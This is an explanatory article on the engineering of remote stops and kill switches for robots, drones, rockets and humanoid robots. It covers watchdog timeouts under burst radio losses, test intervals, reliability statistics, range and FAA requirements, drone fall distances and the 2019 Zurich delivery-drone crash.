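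The timing can be tight. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications* (Melnyk, Tesfay and colleagues, 2018) considers portable control panels for factory machines. The panel has to send a sign-of-life message every 4 to 8 milliseconds, and the watchdog typically allows less than 30 milliseconds, or less than 10 in some applications. According to the paper, losing any safety message would stop the machine. If so, a 1 per cent loss rate with a message every 8 milliseconds would stop it every 0.8 seconds on average, and running for an eight-hour shift without a stop would require 3.6 million messages in a row to arrive.

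A safety protocol also covers only the communication between the two devices. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a protocol called PROFIsafe over industrial Wi-Fi to stop a walking robot. When somebody crosses a light barrier or presses the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sends the robot a stop message. The robot is also meant to stand still if the controller's messages stop arriving. But the program that receives them runs on the robot's ordinary Linux computer, and if that computer hangs, the protocol won't stop the robot. The computer has no safety rating, so the Siemens researchers do not claim certified safety for the whole chain.

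### How long the watchdog should wait

A watchdog with a short timeout stops the machine quickly after a real failure, but it also trips on brief gaps in the signal. Suppose a robot should receive a run message every 100 milliseconds, each message has an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost, and the watchdog trips after three misses in a row. The chance that any three particular messages are all lost is 0.01³, or one in a million.

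If *p* is the probability of losing a message and *n* is the number of consecutive lost messages that trips the watchdog, the average number of messages before a false stop is (1 − *pⁿ*)/((1 − *p*)*pⁿ*). For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 3, this is about 1,010,000 messages, or 28 hours at 10 messages per second. That may be acceptable for one robot, but a warehouse with 100 of them would have a false stop about every 17 minutes.

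Waiting for five misses instead of three reduces false stops to about one every 32 years per robot. But the watchdog then takes 0.5 seconds to trip instead of 0.3, so a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels another 0.4 metres before it starts to brake.

How often the watchdog stops the robot depends strongly on the loss rate. At 5 per cent loss, a watchdog that trips after three misses stops the robot every 14 minutes on average, and one that trips after five stops it about every four days.

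Calculations that assume independent losses overstate how well sending messages more often prevents false stops, because whatever blocks one message usually blocks the next few as well. At 20 messages a second, the watchdog can wait for six misses in a row and still trip after 0.3 seconds. With independent losses of 1 per cent, such a calculation would put false stops more than 1,000 years apart.

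### Why bursts of losses make this worse

Messages are often lost in runs because the cause lasts longer than one message, whether the robot has driven behind a steel rack, a person is standing between the antennas, a phone call is using a neighbouring frequency or the network is busy. Suppose the robot still loses 1 per cent of its messages overall, but each loss is followed by another half of the time. After the first loss, each further loss needed to cause a false stop then has a probability of one half.

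| Misses before the watchdog trips | Time to trip | Travel at 2 m/s | Average time between false stops, independent losses | Average time between false stops, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.6 m | 28 hours | 80 seconds |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 0.8 m | 117 days | 160 seconds |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 1.0 m | 32 years | 320 seconds |

Each extra miss that the watchdog tolerates makes false stops 100 times rarer if losses are independent, but only halves their number in this example of bursts. To get fewer than one false stop in 28 hours, the watchdog would have to wait for 14 misses, or 1.4 seconds, in which the robot travels 2.8 metres. Real bursts may be shorter or longer, so the average loss rate is not enough to set a watchdog, and the designer needs to measure how long the gaps last where the robot will work.

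Bursts of losses also weaken a command-to-stop link. With the same pattern of losses, a command sent three times in quick succession fails once in 400 attempts instead of once in a million. Spreading the repeats over a longer period helps but delays some stops.

A crowded network can cause bursts of late messages even when the signal is strong, and a late message has the same effect on a watchdog as a lost one. Melnyk and colleagues simulated two safety devices, each sending a message every 8 milliseconds, on a Wi-Fi network with 5 to 50 augmented-reality devices that sent much more data. With Wi-Fi's usual method, in which devices wait for a free channel and their messages sometimes collide, the average delay was below 8 milliseconds when there were few augmented-reality devices. The longest delay was always above 8 milliseconds and rose sharply as the number of those devices grew.

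They also simulated a scheme in which the access point tells each device when to send and distinguishes urgent traffic from the rest. Safety messages then met their deadline regardless of how many other devices were present. This was a simulation of network traffic, and scheduling cannot help when a steel rack blocks the signal to a robot.

Bursts of signal loss often recur in the same places. A permission-to-run robot will therefore tend to stop in the same dead spot, and the operator may have to walk over to restart it. Operators who do this several times a day will want to lengthen the watchdog timeout or bypass it. It is safer to move the antenna to a better position, or to add a second radio path that doesn't fade at the same time as the first.

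### The Athena rescue robot

*Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a stop link with three radio paths. The robot, also called Athena, is a 50 kg tracked machine for disaster sites with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. Its remote emergency stop costs about €83 in materials. A handheld unit sends the state of its stop button 20 times a second over Bluetooth and over ESP-NOW, a simple protocol for Wi-Fi chips, and about nine times a second over LoRa, the long-range radio type that the Goodwood kill switch used. When the state changes, the unit sends the new state immediately.

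If the robot receives nothing on any of the three paths for 300 milliseconds, the stop activates. This allows about six misses in a row on each of the faster paths, but only two or three if LoRa alone is working. The receiver must also hold a pin on the robot's power-control board at high voltage to keep the motors enabled. If the receiver loses power, the voltage drops and the motors stop, unlike at Goodwood, where the relay kept the flight controller running. But the remote stop depends on a small microcontroller on the board to read the pin and switch off the motor power. A wired button on the robot's arm bypasses the microcontroller.

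Fabian and colleagues switched the system 1,000 times in each of five settings. With all three paths active, the delay averaged 8 milliseconds in clear view at 12 metres, through a glass door at 12 metres and past a pillar at 3 metres. The longest delays in these settings were 29, 62 and 113 milliseconds respectively. Through a stone wall at 12 metres, the average rose to 33 milliseconds and the longest delay was 128. With LoRa alone in clear view, the average was 249 milliseconds and the longest 268. Athena would travel about 40 cm in that time at full speed.

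These figures show that the radio link is fast, but the team timed how long power took to return after they released the emergency stop, not how long the robot took to stop. They timed the release because the voltage in their measuring circuit takes time to fall when the power goes off, and the 300-millisecond watchdog could also have affected the result. The radio delay should be similar for a stop, since a "stop" message takes about as long to arrive as a "run" message. The full stopping time also includes the time for the motor current to die away and the robot to halt.

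The team also tested no further than 12 metres, well within the range it gives of about 20 metres with obstacles and more than 70 metres without. Long gaps are most likely near the edge of that range. Bluetooth and ESP-NOW share the 2.4 GHz band, so interference there could block both and leave only the slower LoRa path. Even 5,000 successful switchings could not rule out a failure rate of one in 2,000.

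### A stop button that moves between factory cells

A stop button that a worker carries through a factory has to switch from one base station to another. Beuster and colleagues measured how long this takes when IO-Link Wireless, an industrial radio standard, is combined with the safety checks described above. They connected the radios by cable and imitated distance with an adjustable attenuator, which weakens the signal. At each signal strength, they broke the connection and recorded 300 reconnections to a single base station.

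With a strong or moderate signal, reconnecting took 0.48 seconds on average and never more than 0.512. With a weak signal of −87 dBm (a logarithmic measure of received power), the average was 0.84 seconds and the maximum 2.1. At −89 dBm, the average rose to 2.9 seconds and the maximum to 5.9. The safety checks added about 25 milliseconds, so nearly all the delay came from the ordinary radio connection.

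A handover, in which the device leaves one base station and joins another, takes longer. According to the paper's text, the average for good and moderate signals was about 100 milliseconds higher, with outliers of up to about 2.6 seconds. (The table for this test is probably a mistake, because it repeats the reconnection figures, including those for two signal strengths that the researchers left out of the handover test.) At −80 dBm, 99 per cent of handovers took less than 0.95 seconds.

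During a handover, the stop button has no connection to the machine. A watchdog of 300 milliseconds would trip at every crossing between cells, even with a perfect signal. At −80 dBm, a watchdog of 0.95 seconds would still trip at one crossing in 100, and a robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel 1.9 metres before the watchdog tripped. The tests sent signals through shielded cables, which excluded reflections, interference and moving obstacles, so the delays could be longer in a real factory.

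For production cells that change only occasionally, Beuster and colleagues suggest checking the safety link after each change and then re-arming the stop function. Where people or robots move more often, the system could hand over only at a safe moment or in a safe area. They also propose putting two radios in the stop device, so that one could stay connected to the old cell while the other joins the new one, and the button would keep working throughout.

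## Testing whether the override will work when needed

A robot that stops only on command usually keeps working after its kill-switch relay fails, so the fault, unlike a failed drive motor, goes unnoticed until someone tests the switch or needs it. An operator may go years without needing an override, so trust in it depends on how often people test it and how much of the chain each test covers.

### Failures between tests

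Suppose a kill switch fails on average once in 10,000 hours, and its operator tests it every 100 hours and repairs any fault at once. The chance that it fails between two tests is about 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. A failure is equally likely at any point between tests, so a failed switch stays broken for an average of 50 hours. The switch is therefore broken about 0.5 per cent of the time. If an emergency is equally likely at any time, that is also the chance that the override will fail in an emergency.

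For a failure rate *λ* and a test interval *T*, the average chance that the override will fail when needed is roughly *λT*/2. If *λ* is 0.0001 per hour, testing every 1,000 hours instead of every 100 raises that chance from about 0.5 per cent to about 5 per cent. The approximation works only while *λT* is small. The exact expression, 1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*), gives 4.8 per cent for 1,000 hours and 37 per cent for 10,000 hours.

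The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. Suppose the test every 100 hours finds only 90 per cent of them, and an overhaul every 10,000 hours finds the rest, such as a relay too worn to break the full motor current. The switch is then dead for about 5.3 per cent of the time, more than ten times as much as with a complete test. Testing every 10 hours would only lower this to 4.9 per cent, because nearly all the dead time comes from faults that the test can't find.

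### What a run of successful tests proves

If a switch fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim 99.9 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, a builder needs 2,995 tests without a failure, the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. A switch that fails once in 1,000 uses would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. As a rule of thumb, *n* tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate with the same confidence, so after 1,000 such tests the builder can claim only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

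A single failure raises the number of tests needed to about 4,740. Even a switch that fails only once in 10,000 uses has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 tests.

These limits hold only for the conditions of the test. If Athena's remote stop worked in all 1,000 of its switchings through a stone wall, the 0.3 per cent limit applies only to that unit, that wall and that distance. A thousand presses in an afternoon also can't reveal faults that develop over months, such as corrosion or a weakening battery. To show with the same confidence that a switch fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a builder needs about 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, for example 30 units running for six weeks.

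### What rocket ranges demand

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets common requirements for American test ranges. Esrange, a rocket range in northern Sweden, follows it with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*. The standard requires a flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence.

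The Range Commanders Council considers the 0.999 reliability requirement met if the system complies with the rest of the standard, which covers its design, component testing and checks before flight. Nobody has to destroy 3,000 rockets to prove it. The figure is therefore a prediction, and its accuracy depends on those rules. But the rules do address vibration, temperature and ageing, which thousands of presses on a workbench would not test.

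The main design rule is that no single failure may disable the system. Builders normally meet it with two sets of equipment, each with its own battery, cables and connectors. They mount the sets as far apart as they can and, where feasible, in different orientations, so that one impact is less likely to break both. The sets may share passive parts such as antennas. A remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot needs only one independent termination system if its normal control link can also end the flight and cannot overrule the independent system.

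The council is more lenient about false stops. It allows a single fault to trigger the system if the result endangers nobody and the operator formally accepts the risk of losing the vehicle.

Builders first test sample units under conditions harsher than they expect in flight. They then test each unit that will fly, including on a vibration table to expose poor workmanship. The final checks have deadlines, which a range can adjust for a particular vehicle:

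| What the crew tests | Earliest time before flight |
|---|---|
| Receivers and other electronics | 180 days |
| Installed antennas and radio wiring | 90 days |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 4 weeks |
| Low-voltage igniters | 10 days |
| The whole system on the vehicle, with simulators in place of the igniters | 3 days |
| The radio link from the range's own transmitter | 1 hour |

These deadlines shorten the time in which a failure can go unnoticed. If a receiver fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it is dead at launch is 35 per cent when the last test was 180 days earlier, 0.7 per cent after three days and 0.01 per cent after one hour. (There is no division by two here, because the launch comes at the end of the interval.)

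Work on the vehicle can also break something that has just passed a test. The crew must repeat the whole-system test if anyone unplugs a connector or lightning strikes, and normally also if the flight is postponed. They must repeat the radio test if anyone switches off a receiver or the transmitter stops sending its check signal. The igniters stay in a safe condition during the radio test. No pre-flight test fires the explosive charge, so confidence that it will fire has to come from firing others of the same kind.

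### US federal rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its older rules, in Part 417, also covered ground equipment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 417.301* and the sections after it required the command control system, which includes the switches, transmitters and ground antennas, to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 with 95 per cent confidence. Stopping a rocket requires both this system and the equipment on board. If each were only 0.999 reliable, about one stop in 500 would fail.

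The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the launch operator to show the figure by analysis, using a statistically valid model that accounted for every component and the effects of storage, transport and handling.

Part 417 required two independent transmitter systems, with an automatic switch to the backup if the main one lost power, drifted off frequency or stopped responding to commands. The crew had to test this switching within 24 hours of the flight. In normal conditions, the signal reaching the rocket had to be about 16 times as strong as necessary, and in the worst case, four times as strong. Operators also had to protect the equipment from interference that could block a command or create a false one.

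The chance of sending an unwanted command during a flight had to be below one in 10 million, which is 10,000 times stricter than the one-in-1,000 limit for missed stops. The limits differ partly because an unwanted command can occur on any flight, while few flights need a stop. But if one launch in 20 went astray, the limit for missed stops would still allow one every 20,000 launches, far more than one in 10 million. The rest of the gap presumably reflects the danger of an unwanted command when the override is an explosive charge.

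The FAA removed Part 417 from the federal code on 10 March 2026, according to its *Legacy Regulations*, and operators must now comply with Part 450. Part 450 matches the safety system to the harm a failed flight could do, measured as the number of casualties expected if a particular failure happens, averaged over its possible outcomes. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) explains that a value above 0.01, or one casualty per 100 such failures, requires a "highly reliable" system under § 450.145. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a system of reduced reliability under § 450.143 is enough, and at or below 0.001 the operator doesn't need either system.

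Section 450.143 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation*, requires that no credible fault increase the risk to the public. Operators must test the design beyond the conditions they expect, and monitor those conditions in flight to judge how much life the components have left. The section sets no reliability figure, but the FAA's draft circular, published for comment in May 2025, proposes a reliability of 0.900 with 95 per cent confidence as one acceptable way to comply.

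Allowing a safety system to fail one time in ten is consistent with the FAA's thresholds. If a failure would cause 0.01 casualties on average without a safety system, a system that works nine times in ten reduces this to 0.001, the level at which the FAA requires no safety system. This assumes that ending the flight harms nobody.

### How the European drone level compares

EASA states its one-in-100 figure for drone termination equipment per flight hour, whereas the American figures apply to a whole launch. Read as a chance of failure on demand, the European level lies between the two American ones:

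| Requirement | Failures accepted | Clean tests needed to prove it with 95% confidence | How the operator shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range Commanders Council | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Compliance with the full standard |
| EASA, lower-risk drone flights | 1 in 100 | 299 | Declaration, after a checklist and tests |
| FAA draft, reduced reliability | 1 in 10 | 29 | Reliability analysis and compliance with the circular |

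A small drone can do much less damage than a rocket full of propellant, so a weaker requirement is reasonable. It would also be practical to test a drone's kill switch 299 times on the ground, which nobody could do with a destruct charge.

The European method is weaker on independent checking. COIAE, a Spanish professional body for aeronautical engineers, argued in its comments that a competent third party should verify equipment meant for the stricter level of containment. EASA still accepts a declaration, although operators can apply for a design verification and national authorities can require one. Without that verification, the one-in-100 figure depends on the operator having followed the checklist honestly and competently.

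### What a pre-flight test misses

The pilot at Goodwood said that the kill switch had passed a test before take-off. Even if it did, one success is very weak evidence of reliability, because a switch that fails half the time would still pass half of such tests. By the same calculation as before, a single pass rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 95 per cent.

A pre-flight test is better at showing that a particular unit has not already failed, but only at the moment and place of the test. At Goodwood, even repeated tests beside the runway could not have shown whether the relay and battery lead would stay attached once the motors vibrated, or whether the signal would reach the edge of the flying area. A vibration test like those rocket builders use would have been much more likely to expose a loose part, and walking round the boundary with the kill switch could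 have revealed a weak signal.

A good pre-flight test also includes all the people and equipment that a real stop would involve. The spotter types the command on the laptop that will be used in flight, the receiver runs on its flight battery, and somebody checks that the motors actually stop instead of relying on an indicator light. CEN's draft standard doesn't cover cases where a visual observer triggers the stop, so an operator who relies on a spotter, as at Goodwood, would have to design that part of the test without its help.

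Frequent testing takes little effort for a robot that is safe without power. If workers end each eight-hour shift by pressing the wireless stop instead of the ordinary off switch, they test most of the chain every day. At one failure per 10,000 hours of operation, this reduces the average chance of failure on demand to 0.04 per cent for the faults that the test can find. Occasional tests in a clear area while the robot is driving with a full load also help, because a relay that opens at idle may still stick at full current.

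### What continuous monitoring adds

Two-way monitoring shortens the test interval from hours to seconds. The ground unit sends a numbered check message, and the receiver on the machine returns the number with its battery voltage and signal strength. The reply has to depend on the check message, because a receiver that only broadcasts "I am working" shows that its own transmitter works but not that it can receive signals from the ground unit.

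Monitoring of this kind finds a flat battery, a broken antenna or a hung processor almost at once, but it does not normally show whether the relay will open. If monitoring finds 90 per cent of faults and a full test every 100 hours finds the rest, the average chance that the override will fail when needed falls from 0.5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent. The relay then accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, so the full tests are still necessary.

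The old launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations required both tests before flight and monitoring during it. The rocket had to transmit data on the state of its termination system, and the safety crew had to have this data on their displays throughout the flight. Monitoring circuits can also cause failures. For example, a short circuit in a voltage sensor can drain the battery that the sensor measures. The Range Commanders Council therefore applies its rule against single failures to monitoring circuits as well.

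If monitoring shows before take-off that a drone's override has failed, the drone can be kept on the ground. In flight, it is usually safer to land the drone using the normal control link than to cut the power. If a drone goes out of control on average once every 1,000 flight hours and takes five minutes to land, the chance of losing control during the landing is about one in 12,000. The chance is higher if whatever disabled the override also threatens the control link.

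The Range Commanders Council requires an aircraft that flies itself to respond automatically if it loses its termination link, in a way that keeps it inside the evacuated area. For remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, designers may delay automatic termination until both the control link and the termination link are lost. This prevents many false stops, but the council warns that some faults could keep the aircraft from detecting that it has lost its control link, and the termination would then never trigger.

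## What the machine does after its controller is cut off

After an override cuts a machine's power, its motion depends on gravity, friction and any brakes that close by themselves. Engineers call a machine fail-passive if its safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm, is to have no power. Other machines are safe only while something on board keeps working, so an override that shuts everything off makes them dangerous.

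### Safe states by type of machine

| Machine | Without power | Safe state | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed robot arm | Brakes lock the joints | Unpowered | The brakes |
| Wheeled robot | Rolls to a halt, or down a slope | Unpowered, brakes on | The brakes |
| Car in traffic | Stops in its lane | Parked off the road | Steering, brakes, and a driver or driving software |
| Multirotor drone | Falls | Landed | Motors and flight controller |
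| Walking robot | Topples | Standing in balance, or sitting | Leg motors, sensors and balance controller |

The joints of an industrial arm usually have brakes that a spring closes and an electric current holds open, so the arm locks when the current stops. But a gripper that needs power may drop its load, and an arm that has pinned somebody against a bench will hold them there.

A wheeled robot may also need spring-closed brakes. If rolling resistance is 2 per cent of its weight, a robot moving at 2 metres per second coasts for about 10 metres on level ground, and it speeds up on a downhill slope steeper than 2 per cent. Brakes that slow it by 3 metres per second every second stop it in 0.7 metres.

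Cutting a car's engine can leave the car stopped in a motorway lane. A driver behind it at 30 metres per second, who takes two seconds to react and then brakes hard, needs about 125 metres to stop. DARPA could use its disable mode in the desert because there was no ordinary traffic behind the vehicles. On a public road, the override has to hand control to a backup that can still sense the road and steer, such as a remote driver or a second computer.

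### How far a drone falls

A multirotor, a drone held up only by its propellers, falls like a thrown stone when its motors stop. Without air resistance, a drone of mass *m* at height *h* and horizontal speed *v* hits the ground after *t* = √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. It travels a horizontal distance of *vt* and lands with kinetic energy of *mgh* + ½*mv*².

A 10 kg drone that starts falling from 100 metres while flying at 15 metres per second hits the ground 4.5 seconds later and 68 metres further on, with about 11,000 joules of kinetic energy. Halving the speed halves the distance but leaves more than 10,000 joules, because most of the energy comes from the height. Flying at the original speed but at 25 metres also halves the distance, and it cuts the energy to about 3,600 joules.

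This drone hits the ground at an angle of 71 degrees. EASA considers impacts steeper than 60 degrees typical of multirotors and has a separate model for estimating the area at risk from such impacts.

Air resistance reduces how far a drone travels horizontally as it falls, but other effects increase the distance. A drone that is climbing at 5 metres per second when its motors stop lands 8 metres farther away. If the rotors keep turning for 2.5 seconds, as they did in the US Army laboratory's ground test, the drone could travel up to 38 metres before it starts to fall.

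A fixed-wing (aeroplane-shaped) drone can glide much further. If it travels 10 metres forward for every metre it descends, it can glide down from 100 metres and land a kilometre away. *Operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, therefore lists details that operators may need to supply, including the glide ratio for fixed-wing drones and a calculation of the fall for multirotors. NASA's termination system put its aircraft into a spin, which prevents a long glide.

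### Setting a boundary that allows for the fall

If a termination system cuts the power at the edge of the permitted area, the drone lands outside it. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (Afman, Franklin and colleagues, 2016) describes a boundary that allows for the fall. The paper's drone is meant to climb and then drop, producing a few seconds of weightlessness for experiments.

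Three nested volumes limit the drone's flight. The drone must stay inside the outermost one, the geofence, even if it fails. The middle one, the "critical volume", is the largest region in which the drone can lose motor power and still come down inside the geofence. An automatic system cuts the power if the drone leaves this region. The innermost volume is a cone around the planned path, and a drone that leaves it abandons the experiment and flies back to the bottom of the path.

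The power has to go off slightly before the drone crosses the critical boundary, because a fall that starts beyond it can end outside the geofence. The team had not yet flown a weightless manoeuvre when it described this plan.

The margin can take up much of the site. Suppose the 10 kg drone has a permitted area 400 metres square, and the designer adds 15 metres for a one-second delay and 5 metres for position error to the 68 metres the drone travels as it falls. The termination boundary then lies 88 metres inside each edge, which leaves less than a third of the area for flying. With a height limit of 25 metres, just over half is left. The calculation should use the highest speed the drone can reach, because a runaway drone may exceed its speed limit, and the Goodwood pilot had exceeded his even before he lost control.

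A computer can instead track where the drone would land if it lost power, as safety officers do for rockets, and cut the power when that point reaches the edge. A slow drone can then fly close to the edge, but the computer needs its own measurements of speed and position.

European operators usually put the margin outside the area where they plan to fly. The *Volume planner instructions* from dipul, Germany's official drone website, require applicants to define three zones. The drone normally stays in the "flight geography". If it leaves, it enters the "contingency volume", where the pilot or autopilot tries to bring it back or stop it. The "ground risk buffer" lies beyond that and must be wide enough for the drone to come down in if the attempt fails.

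Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, a commercial tool based on the German aviation authority's guide, finds the width of the contingency volume by adding up several distances, including position errors, the distance flown before anybody reacts, and the braking distance. A multirotor brakes by leaning back. At speed *v* and tilt *φ*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*g* tan *φ*) to stop, which is 20 metres for a drone flying at 15 metres per second and leaning by 30 degrees. A one-second reaction adds another 15 metres.

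EASA's *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021) warns operators not to assume that a terminated drone will crash inside the operational volume, the two inner zones. It accepts termination as long as the chance of the drone leaving the buffer is small enough to protect people beyond it. People inside the buffer also count, because under EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), operators determine the risk on the ground partly from the population density in the operational volume and the buffer together. A fast, high flight near a town may therefore be harder to get approved, even if the drone never flies over it.

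### What parachutes and propeller cutting change

A parachute greatly reduces the energy of the impact, but the drone needs a larger landing area downwind. A 10 kg drone descending at 5 metres per second lands with 125 joules of vertical energy, about a ninetieth of what it would have after the 100-metre fall. A wind of 8 metres per second raises the total energy to 445 joules and carries the drone 160 metres during the 20-second descent.

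*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018) lists several other limits of parachutes. A parachute needs a minimum height to open, so it doesn't help just after take-off. Its lines can tangle if the drone is tumbling, and somebody has to inspect and refold it regularly. If a runaway drone is climbing at full throttle, opening the parachute at once may not be best, because the landing point becomes less certain with height. The paper also cites a French limit of 69 joules on impact energy. To meet it in still air, the 10 kg drone would have to descend at no more than 3.7 metres per second.

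A parachute can also cause false stops. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice 200 V1, unexpected launch of ballistic parachute recovery system* describes two routine flights at Inverness in autumn 2019 that ended when the parachute fired without a command. In the first, the parachute system was loose on the airframe and vibration most likely set it off. Investigators could not establish the cause of the second.

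Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues propose cutting the propellers instead. On each arm of the drone, a small motor pushes a blade into the path of the spinning propeller and trims it to a set length. The shortened propellers can't hold the drone up even at full throttle, but they produce enough lift to slow and steer the descent. Nobody can cancel the stop in flight, because the drone needs new propellers before it can fly normally.

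The team designed the cutter for a kind of runaway it had experienced. As one of its drones was landing, the throttle rose without a command from the pilot. The flight controller kept the aircraft stable as it climbed and drifted about 100 yards, until the battery ran low and it fell. At Goodwood, the controller also kept the drone level while the throttle stayed frozen. Trimming the propellers would probably have brought both aircraft down upright.

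If the flight controller has failed completely, however, a drone with shortened propellers tumbles as it would without power. If the cutter on one arm failed, lift would also be uneven. The researchers had built a proof of concept and were still testing a prototype. They gave no figures for descent speed.

### The Zurich accident

A delivery drone crashed in Zurich on 9 May 2019 after its emergency system had stopped its motors as intended. *Final Report No. 2390*, by the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB), identifies it as SUI-9903, a Matternet M2 with four propellers. It had carried blood samples for Swiss Post to a university site and was flying back empty to the University Hospital.

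The drone's termination system released a parachute by melting the wire that held it in its container, and then stopped the motors. An error check in the flight controller triggered the system, so it was not an out-of-band override. But once the motors have stopped, the drone descends the same way whatever triggered the system.

The flight controller had three sets of motion sensors. Its software, based on a version from May 2017, could run only two calculations of the drone's position and attitude at once, so the manufacturer had to choose which two sets to use. If the two results disagreed, the software could not identify the wrong one. With three calculations, it could have rejected the one that differed from the others.

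Forty-seven seconds after take-off, all three sets of sensors began to record strong vibrations. Two seconds later, the third set's readings diverged sharply from those of the first two, which still agreed. The software was using the first and third sets. The drone began to rock violently, tilting past its limit of 20 degrees. After another 22 seconds, the results from the two sets in use had diverged so far that the flight controller triggered the termination system, about 100 metres above the ground.

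The parachute came out, but its rope ran over a sharp edge where it was attached to the drone. When the parachute opened, the jolt pulled the rope against this edge and it snapped. The drone fell into a wood about 50 metres from a group of kindergarten children and two teachers. Nobody was hurt. None of them had heard the warning signal, although people at the crash site later found it still sounding faintly. (The log puts the impact two seconds after the termination. A fall from 100 metres takes 4.5 seconds, so the height or one of the times is probably wrong.)

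The investigators could not establish what had caused the vibrations but thought a bird strike or a damaged propeller was most likely. The parachute's weakness was easier to foresee, since an industry standard published the previous September already required that no sharp edge damage the lines. In a statement reprinted by DroneDJ, Matternet said that the termination had triggered as expected and that its parachute system had never failed before.

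The impact would have been dangerous even if the parachute had worked. The STSB calculates that the drone would have landed with 118 joules of energy when empty and 165 when fully loaded. Many authorities treat 80 joules as the threshold for a fatal injury, and in 2021 the FAA set limits of about 15 and 34 joules for drones that fly over people. Without the parachute, the impact energy was probably about 12,000 joules, ignoring air resistance.

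In January, a drone of the same type had stopped its rotors and come down on Lake Zurich under its parachute. A short circuit had probably cut the power to its satellite positioning, according to IPC's *Swiss Post to resume drone flights for medical services* (2019), a news item from an association of postal companies. *SR 589* (2025), a page from the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), repeats the investigators' finding that the drone was still flying stably. It might have landed under power, either by itself or with a pilot steering it by sight, so the termination worked but looks very much like a false stop.

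In both cases, the flight director had no chance to step in. He could command a drone to land, hover or return, but the data he saw in May did not show the vibrations. STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 589* (2023) therefore asked FOCA to ensure that the manufacturer revised the trigger, so that the drone would try a controlled abort before stopping its motors and releasing the parachute.

The January flight supports this more strongly than the May flight. In May, the drone was already rocking out of control, and an attempt to land might have failed or taken it somewhere worse. A controlled abort therefore needs a limit. For example, the termination system could give the drone a fixed time to land before cutting its power, and cut it sooner if the drone tumbled or approached the boundary from which a fall would end outside the permitted area.

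FOCA replied that it supported the recommendation in principle, but that EASA was responsible for drone design. It also argued that the European risk assessment already required operators to have procedures for technical faults, and considered the recommendation fully implemented. The STSB accepted this. The reply is not entirely convincing, because a written procedure doesn't help an operator whose drone stops its motors before anyone can react.

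Matternet also switched to the two sets of sensors that were insulated from vibration, fitted a second parachute rope, covered the contact points with steel and installed a louder siren. Its list of changes, which it describes as incomplete, doesn't include an attempt to land before termination.

The STSB also recommended more motors. A drone that can lose a motor and still fly needs its last resort less often. A drone with four motors cannot stay up if one fails, but one with six can still land after losing two that are not next to each other. If each motor fails once in 1,600 hours, a drone with four will have a motor failure about every 400 hours. The STSB puts the chance that two of six fail in the same hour at 1 in 85,000, but it counts each pair twice, so the figure should be about 1 in 170,000. These figures assume that motors fail independently.

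### A humanoid that has to stay balanced

A walking robot stays upright by constantly correcting its posture, so even standing still requires power, sensors and software. If it loses power it falls over, which is itself a hazard, yet machinery safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe. Ding and colleagues, the Siemens researchers who stopped a humanoid over industrial Wi-Fi, call this problem the "fail-passive gap".

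To locate this gap, they surrounded the robot with safety equipment that engineers already know how to certify. The robot, a Unitree G1 EDU, moved a one-inch cube between two stations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the space. A light curtain guarded the open side, using a row of beams to detect anyone who crossed it. After a stop, the robot could not move again until an operator acknowledged the event.

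Ding and colleagues compared the chain from light curtain to robot with a Siemens reference design for stopping an ordinary machine. The Siemens design ends in two contactors, heavy-duty relays that cut the machine's power.

| Part of the chain | Reference design | Dangerous failures per billion hours | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button and its monitoring | 0.91 | Light curtain and emergency stop button |
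| Evaluation | Safety controller | 5.00 | Safety controller |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 | Wi-Fi link, robot's computer and balance controller; no failure rate known |
| Whole chain | | 7.35 | No figure possible |

The reference design would have about 7.4 dangerous failures per billion hours, which puts it in the highest class of the standard ISO 13849-1. A second standard, IEC 62061, gives 12.4 per billion hours, assuming that a tenth of the failures in duplicated parts have a common cause. Both figures are for the reference equipment, and the researchers would have to recalculate them for the devices in the humanoid cell. They could do this for detection and evaluation, but not for the reaction, because a balance controller of unknown reliability replaces the contactors there.

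The robot's reaction also takes up most of the stopping time. The light curtain, safety controller and radio link together take about 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 to 1 second to stop. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, using their measured radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the delay reached the 192 milliseconds their watchdog allows, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

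This determines how far away the light curtain has to be. The relevant standard uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so in 1.3 seconds a person could cover about 2 metres, which is more than the width of the robot's workspace. The curtain has to be at least that far from the nearest point the robot can reach, and further if the robot might be walking towards it.

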